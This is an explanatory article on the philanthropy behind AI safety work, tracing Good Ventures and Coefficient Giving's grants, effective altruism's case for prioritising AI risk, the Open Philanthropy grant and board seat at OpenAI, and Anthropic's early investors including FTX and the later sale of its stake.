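# Who funds AI safety: effective altruist money, Coefficient Giving, and ties to Anthropic and other frontier labs

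## How philanthropic money reaches AI safety groups

A small set of donors pays for much of the research and policy work aimed at preventing catastrophes from artificial intelligence. The largest are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded and which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Both organisations have close links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good, and to act on the answer. Some donors in this circle also put early money into OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable AI models (frontier labs), and some people have worked for both funders and labs. The significance of these links depends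 partly on how the money reaches recipients and who has a say over it.

### How some effective altruists came to put AI first

The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord belonged to the group that coined the name "effective altruism", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What's Effective Altruism?* (2023). In a definition that Giving Compass reprinted, MacAskill describes it as both an intellectual project to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources and a practical project to use the findings to improve the world. He tentatively defines "good" as the wellbeing of everyone affected, counted impartially.

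The definition doesn't specify any causes, so adherents have to argue for each one. They usually consider how large the problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much extra money or work would help. A problem has to do reasonably well on all three. A neglected problem may lack funders because nobody can make progress on it, as Tuna pointed out in a 2026 interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

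*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that MacAskill co-founded, shows how this reasoning led from poverty to AI. The organisation's founders started in 2009 with global health, where a donation of about $3,000 to a well-chosen charity can save a child's life, while British and American agencies will spend over $1 million to save one. They moved on to factory farming, and then to people not yet born. Much of the argument depends on that last step. If the Earth stays habitable for 100 million years, with one generation per century, a million generations are still to come. A war that kills everyone is then far worse than one that kills 99 per cent, because the survivors of the second could rebuild. MacAskill helped to coin the word "longtermism" for the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. People who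 accept it look for dangers that could end civilisation for good, and 80,000 Hours now ranks the risks of advanced AI highest, including loss of human control and dictators using AI to concentrate power. A reader who gives little weight to people not yet born need not accept this argument, but could still prioritise AI if they expect a disaster within a lifetime.

*Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, estimates that "a few thousand" researchers work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems further human values), compared with hundreds of thousands or even millions of people who work to make AI more powerful. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. The estimates probably differ because there is no settled definition of who counts, but by either one, this work is neglected relative to work on making AI more powerful.

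Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, set out its case for working on AI risk in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and called tractability his biggest reservation. He had long thought that technical safety work would be useless by the time it mattered, because AI would by then look nothing like it did in 2016. He changed his mind because he had come to see at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within 20 years, and because conversations with researchers had persuaded him that some problems could already be studied, such as how to prevent a reinforcement learning system from tampering with its own reward signal.

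Karnofsky called much of his reasoning highly debatable, guessed that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, and warned that publicity about the risks could provoke premature regulation. He argued from expected value that a small chance of affecting an enormous outcome can be worth more than a good chance of affecting a modest one. Tuna took longer to feel the urgency. She told Stanford PACS that her heart was in global health, and that the pace of AI progress and her trust in the colleagues closest to the subject persuaded her. Staff judgment therefore shaped the donors' priorities as well as their individual grants.

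### The path of a dollar

Moskovitz and Tuna first choose a legal vehicle for the money they give. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several that award the grants its staff recommend: the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. The Action Fund is a "social welfare organization", which US tax law allows to lobby much more freely than a charity.

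The type of legal vehicle a donor chooses determines who has the power to spend the money. In a foundation the directors decide, so a donor who sits on the board keeps a vote. Good Ventures' directors are Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, according to the grant-research service Grantable's summary of a 2024 tax filing. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives irrevocably, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later, but the charity owns the money and can refuse a recommendation.

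Coefficient Giving acts as an adviser. Its staff look for promising groups, investigate them and recommend grants. Most of these staff work for a limited liability company and a research nonprofit, neither of which makes grants itself. "Coefficient Giving funds X" is therefore shorthand for "Coefficient Giving's staff recommended a grant to X, and a foundation or fund paid for it". Staff do not vote on recommendations. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants there, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* around the end of 2024 that even the AI-focused staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough.

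Good Ventures can still refuse grants that its adviser recommends. In 2024 it announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, and would by default stop expanding into new ones. Muehlhauser confirmed that the foundation had also told his colleagues it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, and that they took such grants to other donors instead. One commenter in the same discussion claimed that Good Ventures had earlier turned down almost none of the recommendations it received, and that it still supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that the adviser influenced. Muehlhauser rejected the 95 per cent figure, especially for his own team.

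Some money passes through pooled funds, which combine money from several donors. Donors choose which fund to support, and the fund's staff pick the grants. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name, it also turned its grant programmes into pooled funds open to outside donors. Donors who expect to give more than $250,000 a year and want to pick individual grants can instead ask for a "menu" that matches their priorities.

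Smaller donors can give through other pooled funds. In 2026, EA Funds announced a Transformative AI Fund to succeed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017. A full-time team chooses the new fund's grants, which are typically below $150,000 and will not exceed about $1 million for the foreseeable future. EA Funds argues that donors do better through a pooled fund because its staff hear of small projects early, can compare thousands of applications and spread the paperwork over many grants. It made this argument while asking for donations, and it conceded that some well-connected donors can find better opportunities on their own.

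A grant can also go to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients, which is called regranting. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2022 Regranting Challenge gave $150 million to organizations such as the Gates Foundation to pass on in fields they knew better. Each intermediary adds a decision-maker between the donor and the work, and makes it harder for outsiders to see who funded the work.

The grantee makes the last decision, which is how to spend the money. A project grant ties the money to a stated purpose, while general support leaves the group free to spend it on whatever its mission requires. Depending on one funder can limit that freedom, since the group will want the grant renewed. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), which explains a $30 million grant, says staff were often hesitant to provide too large a share of any organisation's budget. They were comfortable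 with their share of OpenAI's budget because it had other income, but less comfortable with their share at their other AI grantees.

### Why the foundation and its adviser are separate

After a year of exploring, Tuna chose to have Good Ventures work with GiveWell, a research group that looks for highly cost-effective charities, instead of hiring its own grantmakers as large foundations normally do. An early statement by GiveWell's leadership on Open Philanthropy's website described the arrangement as "a partnership, not a merger", in which the two would act as one team where their interests overlapped but remain separate legal entities with different people in charge. The joint project became Open Philanthropy, which separated from GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

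Coefficient Giving says it is also kept separate from Good Ventures because it always meant to serve other donors, which a foundation's in-house staff could hardly do. For years this was mostly an aspiration, because helping Tuna and Moskovitz give away their own money took up the team's capacity. By 2025, according to Tuna, it directed over $200 million from other donors.

Coefficient Giving's main donors also help govern it. Tuna chairs the boards of both the company and the research nonprofit, and Moskovitz sits on both. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, also sits on both, and GiveWell's co-founder Elie Hassenfeld sits on the company's. Makan, the third director of Good Ventures, was on the research nonprofit's board when the organisation still published Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, but Rakesh Mehta has since taken that seat. According to that page, Tuna and Moskovitz accounted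 for most of the grantmaking and covered the operating costs. When a group counts its independent funders, a Good Ventures grant made on Coefficient Giving's advice therefore counts as one.

### What "AI safety" pays for

Coefficient Giving's fund for this work is called Navigating Transformative AI. My Research Connect, a funding directory, says in *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* that the fund covers technical research, governance and policy work, and "capacity building", which largely means recruiting and training people for the field. Tuna groups the work differently. Her first category is showing what the most advanced systems can do, which includes both evaluations of dangerous capabilities and journalism. Her second is technical and policy safeguards, and her third is the supply of trained people.

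Some grants from the Open Philanthropy years give an idea of the range:

- **Technical research:** the University of Texas at Austin received a grant for work on AI safety and computational complexity theory, which appears in the grant list Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.
- **Evaluation:** SecureBio received $37,000 to improve AI benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute $358,850 to define and forecast "tripwire" tests of advanced AI.
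- **Policy:** the Safe AI Forum received $1,167,513 in two grants, the subject of Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*, and the research centre GovAI $2.5 million in general support.
- **Training:** Speculative Technologies received $500,000 for a leadership programme.

The funding categories overlap, so any total for "policy" or "research" depends on who sorted the grants. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, covered training and mentorship as well as research. AI safety funding has also gone to a frontier lab. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million when most of the lab's work was advancing the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy said it hoped to influence the lab's approach to safety, and it expected more from the partnership than from the money itself.

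### Kinds of tie, and what makes a conflict of interest

The OpenAI grant involved nearly every kind of tie between funders and labs. Open Philanthropy disclosed most of them in a short note at the end of its explanation of the grant. The note names Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were then researchers at OpenAI; Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Every example in the table comes from this case except the shareholding, which comes from *Effective altruism in depth*.

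| Tie | Example |
|---|---|
| Grant | Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI. |
| Shareholding | Open Philanthropy invested early in Impossible Foods, which makes vegan burgers. |
| Employment or advisory role | Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. |
| Board or trustee seat | Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board as part of the partnership. |
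| Family | Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. |
| Friendship or shared housing | Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house. |

A tie is direct when money, shares, a job or a seat passes between the lab and the organisation or person in question, and indirect when it runs through a third party. The grant and the board seat tied Open Philanthropy to OpenAI directly. Karnofsky's engagement tied him to OpenAI indirectly, through his fiancée's brother. Third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a lab's models or review its safety claims, have a direct tie if the lab pays them and an indirect one if they are paid by a donor who owns shares in the lab. In the indirect case, the evaluator may never have received anything from the lab. A direct tie is not necessarily stronger than an indirect one, since a donor who covers most of an evaluator's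 budget may matter more to it than a lab that once paid for a small test.

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a second interest could bias a judgment, whether or not it does. A referee whose brother plays for one of the teams has a conflict of interest even if every call is correct. It is much easier to check whether someone has a conflict of interest than whether it biased them. Karnofsky had one over the OpenAI grant because he led the organisation that had to judge whether the grant was a good use of donors' money, and his future brother-in-law worked for OpenAI. This does not imply that he favoured OpenAI.

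A tie becomes a conflict of interest when someone has to make a judgment that the tie could bias. Two housemates at different organisations, for example, have a conflict once one of them has to assess the other's work or decide on the other's funding. Disclosure lets outsiders allow for a conflict but does not end it. Limiting the money weakens the conflict, as when Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's operations at 20 per cent of its operating expenses. A group can also turn the money down. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and would do so again, depending partly on whether the centre could use more money. A commenter under his post replied that, as they recalled, the centre had for a time avoided Open Philanthropy's funding because of conflicts of interest.

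## 2011 to 2020: the first AI safety grants and the OpenAI grant

### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

Moskovitz and Tuna committed to giving their money away before they had worked out where it should go. According to Wikipedia's article *Good Ventures*, Moskovitz in 2010 signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Tuna came across GiveWell through the philosopher Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*, and in 2011 she quit her job to work on Good Ventures full time.

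Tuna joined GiveWell's board that April, and in December she announced substantial grants from Good Ventures to the charities GiveWell rated highest. *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (Karnofsky, 2012) explains that by mid-2012 the two organisations shared a list of priorities and divided the work. If someone brought Tuna an idea in an area GiveWell was managing, she would pass it to GiveWell instead of evaluating it herself. Karnofsky wondered why so few other organisations worked this way, and acknowledged that the arrangement might be a bad idea.

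GiveWell's usual method would probably never have led it to AI, because it chose its areas of focus in advance and disqualified charities that fell outside them. It started GiveWell Labs to escape these limits, and in August 2014 GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) wrote that the project was becoming extremely different from the search for evidence-backed charities serving the global poor. "Open" meant both open to any cause and open about its reasoning. The project was then only a name, a logo and a website, and its staff belonged to either GiveWell or Good Ventures. It had still not separated from GiveWell when it announced the OpenAI grant.

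### Whose advice led to AI

Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority in March 2015, and Karnofsky made it a major one in 2016. He committed senior staff time more than money because few groups were ready to take large grants. The only comparably large private donor he knew of was Elon Musk, who had turned his attention to OpenAI, a new research nonprofit.

Open Philanthropy often went on to fund the people who had persuaded it that AI mattered. Its staff had talked for years with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that had warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that these conversations contributed to its decision to investigate the subject. Its technical advisers in 2016 included Christiano, Amodei, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

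Karnofsky worried that he was in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. To test this, his team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and 25 agreed. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. But most of the 25 had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent people whom Karnofsky thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were therefore a fairly weak check on the advisers, and Karnofsky still listed the echo chamber among his reservations.

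### The early grants

The sums grew quickly. These seven grants come to about $98.6 million, though Open Philanthropy made other AI grants in the same years.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Projects of up to three years |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Five years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | One year |
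| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | Three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55,000,000 | Five years |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | Two years |

OpenAI and the Georgetown centre account for $85 million of the total. OpenAI mostly worked on making AI more capable, and the Georgetown centre advises governments on technology and security, so neither was mainly a safety research group.

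The 2015 grant supplemented a $10 million donation by Musk to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then run by volunteers. The institute had invited proposals for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", using about $6 million of Musk's donation. Nearly 300 teams applied. Howie Lempel, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed the first-round proposals with Amodei's help, and Open Philanthropy concluded that good proposals would go unfunded. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates the resulting grant to August 2015. Together the two donors funded 37 projects.

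The field was so small that the same people often held different roles in it. The winning projects included one at MIRI and ones led by Christiano and by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute run the competition, later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Open Philanthropy also noticed that the institute had a conflict of interest, because it was asking for money while advising on how much the proposals deserved. Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's estimate had implied.

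Open Philanthropy next funded Russell's centre at Berkeley. Russell did not plan to announce the centre without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor who might soon provide it. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of AI research and let young researchers build careers in safety. It also forecast a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who also helped it choose grants, would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation.

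Open Philanthropy examined MIRI much more closely. MIRI's main research programme, "Agent Foundations", used mathematics to study how a highly reliable AI system should reason. MIRI submitted five recent results. Two of the four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, eight outside academics reviewed some of them, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, even if it had made progress, so the result did not settle whether it had.

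Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave $500,000, partly because it wasn't sure of its assessment and partly to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI systems the right values. It wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing this support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. In 2017, before that period had passed, it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. A further grant followed in 2019, which Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* attributes to the Committee for Effective Altruism Support.

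Open Philanthropy moved into government policy on a large scale with its grant to the Georgetown centre. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* confirms that the grant was $55 million. The money launched the centre as a think tank under Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy thought national security officials paid too much attention to staying ahead in technology and too little to accidents and arms races. It worried that the centre might prompt premature regulation of AI, and it said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. The centre's first director of strategy, Helen Toner, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and later took Karnofsky's place on OpenAI's board.

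### What the OpenAI grant bought

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership in which it would recommend general support of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

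Good Ventures records the $30 million as a grant for general support, so neither the foundation nor Moskovitz and Tuna gained a stake in OpenAI from it.

Open Philanthropy wanted a board seat partly because it expected the organisations that built very powerful AI to determine whether their researchers could do safety work, whether peers respected that work, and how governments discussed the risks. A funder that only supported outside groups would have little influence over any of this. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the most likely to become such organisations.

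It then had to explain why OpenAI should get so much more than any safety group had received. It argued that if very powerful AI was many decades away, there would be time to try other things, and the grant might not matter much. But if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risks. Karnofsky reasoned in terms of expected value, so even a modest chance of helping in the second case could justify a large grant.

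When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 OpenAI had moved towards that view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements that remained. Open Philanthropy promised to review the partnership informally every year and in more depth after three years. One of its tests was whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

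### The relationships it disclosed

The disclosure covered Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei, his shared house, and Dario Amodei and Christiano's work as technical advisers. The advisory work was relevant to the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates rested "in large part" on its technical advisers' views, and it consulted them again while investigating the grant. It did not say which advisers it consulted, or whether Amodei and Christiano stood aside. It had been more careful with MIRI, asking for recent work partly to avoid papers that Christiano might have helped to write. Open Philanthropy also counted the existing informal relationships with OpenAI's staff as an advantage, because they would make communication easier. They probably did, but they also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI impartially.

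This doesn't show that the advisers steered the money to their employer. OpenAI and DeepMind were unsurprising choices in 2017, and Open Philanthropy also talked to other AI labs and safety groups before it decided. The disclosure leaves out one financial tie. Open Philanthropy mentioned a third AI company, Vicarious, as a possible candidate for this kind of partnership, and according to Wikipedia, Good Ventures had invested in Vicarious in 2012. That investment gave Good Ventures no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, but readers might have wanted to know about it.

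After the grant, Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei married. She joined her brother at OpenAI, and both became vice-presidents while Karnofsky was on the board that oversaw the company. He has since disclosed that he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic, where he works on safety planning.

### How the board seat ended

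Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, was still on OpenAI's board while she was building a competitor. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* dates Karnofsky's resignation to autumn 2021 and gives this potential conflict as the reason. OpenAI issued no press release and the exact date is unknown, but its website stopped listing him as a director between October and November. If Loeber's dates are right, Karnofsky stayed on the board for most of a year after the Amodeis left.

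Karnofsky was looking for a replacement and invited Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, to join the board, according to the Financial Times interview *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*. She joined in September 2021. OpenAI presented the appointment as a gain for its work on safety, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was delighted. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have kept any formal right to a board seat after Karnofsky left. Its grant announcement had specified how long the funding would last, but not how long it would hold the seat.

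Christiano's ties to OpenAI have outlasted those of the other two. He left the company to start the Alignment Research Center but more recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

### Was it worth $30 million?

Critics object that the grant gave money and credibility to OpenAI, which set up a for-profit arm in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft and became one of the leading developers of the technology that Open Philanthropy was worried about. An endorsement from a funder known for its concern about AI risk may also have reassured people who would otherwise have been suspicious of OpenAI. That effect is hard to measure, and it would not have depended much on the size of the grant.

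Whether the money itself sped OpenAI up depends on what would have happened without it. One defender of the grant, who had reviewed correspondence from 2016 and discussed it with Karnofsky, thought it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started anyway. Its founders had announced pledges of up to $1 billion. On this view, without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash earlier, and so raised outside money and created its for-profit arm sooner. The original donors might also have given more.

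A critic replied that AI research is unpredictable, and that more money buys more attempts. The critic compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a very impressive model. On these invented numbers, $30 million would give a lab with no other money a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. A lab that could already afford 300 draws would have a 95 per cent chance, and the grant would add only about one percentage point. The comparison supports the critic only if OpenAI would have struggled to collect on its pledges or raise money elsewhere. OpenAI raised far larger sums soon afterwards, so the grant probably had a small effect on how fast it progressed.

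It is harder to say what Open Philanthropy got in return. In a later interview, Karnofsky said that the seat had let it help with governance at a crucial early stage, and he acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. The defender said that, while on the board, Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Neither account identifies a decision that OpenAI made differently because he was there. Boards do most of their work in private, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that he had no influence, but it means outsiders can't apply the test that Open Philanthropy set for itself in 2017.

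Some effective altruists think the real mistake was letting the influence lapse. A board seat matters most when a company becomes powerful, and Karnofsky gave his up about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His reason for leaving grew out of a relationship that Open Philanthropy had disclosed when it made the grant, although nobody could have known then that the Amodeis would start a rival company. Toner continued to represent similar concerns on the board for two more years. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and she left the board.

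## 2021 and 2022: Anthropic's first investors and the collapse of FTX

### A new lab and its first $124 million

Dario and Daniela Amodei and the colleagues who left OpenAI with them wanted to study safety on large AI models they trained themselves, which takes far more computing power than a nonprofit research group can normally afford. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), seven former OpenAI employees who had left over disagreements about AI safety founded Anthropic in February 2021. The other five founders were Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Kaplan, a physicist, had been a consultant to OpenAI, so "employee" describes him only loosely. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* gives a higher number because it includes early staff as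 well as founders.

The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' returns. It could therefore sell shares, which OpenAI could not do while it was only a nonprofit.

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, its first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led the round. The other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Anthropic did not name the rest. The money was for research that needed a lot of computing, and Amodei expected the company to focus on research in the immediate term.

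Anthropic did not publish what each investor paid or what the company was worth. PitchBook, which collects data on private companies, puts the valuation at about $461 million, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), in the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev, gives $623 million. Investors quote valuations either before or after adding the new money, but that can't fully explain the gap between these figures, which is larger than the $124 million round. If both figures include the new money, the first investors bought between 20 and 27 per cent of the company.

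### Which investors had ties to effective altruism

Tallinn had worked on the dangers of AI for years. He co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, which distributed Musk's money for AI safety research in 2015. According to NDTV Profit, CNBC reported that he and Amodei became close through the effective altruism community, and people familiar with the investment told CNBC that he didn't expect to make a profit.

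Before investing, Tallinn asked Amodei to seek offers from venture capital firms, according to *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito. He wanted to take another investor's place without adding money that would speed up the development of AI. If Anthropic was going to raise $124 million anyway, an investor who cared about safety could replace one who didn't without giving the company more money to spend on computers.

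This reasoning assumes that Anthropic could have raised the same amount elsewhere and that the investors Tallinn displaced did not put their money into a rival lab instead. The first assumption, if true, also weakens the claim that effective altruists made Anthropic possible, because a company with good offers from venture capitalists could have started without Tallinn, though it is unclear whether Amodei had such offers.

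Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic, whereas OpenAI had received a grant. Tuna told Forbes India that he invested "before it was obvious" that the labs would make money. NDTV Profit describes the investment as going through Open Philanthropy, but Anthropic listed Moskovitz himself, and Forbes India also attributes the investment to him and the OpenAI grant to the couple's foundation. Who made the investment matters because a donor can keep the profit on a personal investment, while a foundation has to use its profit for charity. The couple moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to remove any appearance of a conflict of interest.

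The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Polaris Ventures, is a grantmaker that grew out of effective altruism. The other two named investors, Schmidt and McClave, have no well-known ties to the movement. AI Business linked McClave to a company called Infotech, though Anthropic gave only his name. Three of the five named investors had ties to effective altruism, but outsiders can't work out how much of the $124 million came from them without knowing the individual amounts.

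### The founders' own ties

Some of the people who received the money also had links to the movement. Giving What We Can, which MacAskill co-founded, asks people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Dario Amodei and Clark have both publicly signed the pledge. Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to MacAskill, has signed it too.

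Transformer also points to Ben Mann, who published a 2019 blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". It calls Mann a co-founder, but he is not among the seven founders that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists from the company's 2026 prospectus. Either way, his post is unusually direct evidence because he chose the label himself, before Anthropic existed.

Kaplan came to AI more through friendship. In a recorded conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, he said he had got bored with physics and wanted more time with his friends. Amodei recalled showing him results from AI models until he accepted how general they were. Kaplan also had some contact with Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Its *Jared Kaplan, Assistant Professor, Department of Physics and Astronomy, Johns Hopkins University* records a conversation about how to interest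 physicists in reducing the risks of AI, perhaps through a conference, research grants or a summer programme for undergraduates. The conversation shows an interest in the problem, but it is weaker evidence of commitment to effective altruism than a pledge or a public declaration.

Olah had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky. She told Wired that she was not an expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, criticises both remarks for suggesting that Anthropic had little connection to effective altruism, and cites Karnofsky's role in the movement and his job at Anthropic.

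The critics have a point about the impression these remarks leave. But Daniela Amodei was describing how she thinks of herself, and a person can share many of a movement's ideas, and marry one of its leaders, without joining it. She has also compared her position to overlapping with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. That comparison fits the evidence better, at least for the founders as a group. Their pledges and friendships show where some of their ideas about giving came from, but not that anyone in the movement could tell them how to run the company.

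### FTX buys in

In 2022 Anthropic, which had about 40 staff, raised $580 million in a second funding round to build what it called "large-scale experimental infrastructure". Sam Bankman-Fried led the round. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then the best-known donor in effective altruism after Moskovitz and Tuna. Two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, but Anthropic's list of investors does not include Moskovitz.

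FTX paid $500 million, or 86 per cent of the round, but sources differ on when. Protos' *Amazon’s $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* dates the purchase to April 2022, while FTX's lawyers said in a court filing, reported by Unchained, that an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay paid in October 2021. Both dates could be right if FTX paid before the round closed.

The two rounds together raised $704 million. Ámbito reports that Tallinn invested $60 million across both, so he and FTX supplied $560 million, or just under 80 per cent of the total. Including Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research would raise the share. By this measure, Anthropic depended heavily on investors with ties to effective altruism for its first two years.

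Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, invested most of that money, but he used funds that FTX's customers had deposited with the exchange. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk exposed a hole in FTX's finances, and the company filed for bankruptcy that month. A year later a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy.

### How the estate sold the shares

Anthropic kept the $500 million. The shares FTX had received in return passed to its bankruptcy estate, which sells a failed company's assets to repay creditors. By mid-2023, according to Semafor's *FTX's big AI bet could help bail out customers*, the investment bank Perella Weinberg was offering the shares to potential buyers. Anthropic was then worth $4.6 billion. The bankers debated whether to sell all the shares or keep some in case AI companies became more valuable. Creditors generally want to be repaid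 soon, and a bankruptcy estate is not set up to make speculative investments in technology companies.

The delay paid off. FTX asked the court in February 2024 for permission to sell its stake in Anthropic, and the judge approved the sale procedure that month, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* explains that the estate's lawyers kept their target price secret to avoid weakening the bidding.

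The estate then sold the shares in two batches. In the first, in March 2024, funds managed by Fidelity agreed to buy nearly 1.5 million shares for more than $44 million (Blockworks, *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*). About two months later, the estate sold its remaining 15 million shares at $30 each, for just over $452 million (crypto.news, *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*). The largest buyer in the second batch was the venture capital firm G Squared.

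The estate therefore received about $1.34 billion in total, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. FTX's lawyers put the stake at 7.84 per cent of Anthropic in January 2024, when the company was valued at around $18.4 billion, according to press reports. Those figures would make the stake worth $1.44 billion, only about 7 per cent more than the estate received. The profit went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors.

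### The Future Fund and the money that went back

Separately from his investments, Bankman-Fried gave money away through his charity, the FTX Foundation, which made grants through a programme called the Future Fund. Nonprofits connected with effective altruism had made plans around money it had promised them. Transformer recounts that when FTX collapsed, some of that money never arrived, and some groups that had already received grants faced "clawbacks", in which a bankruptcy estate recovers money that the failed company paid out earlier.

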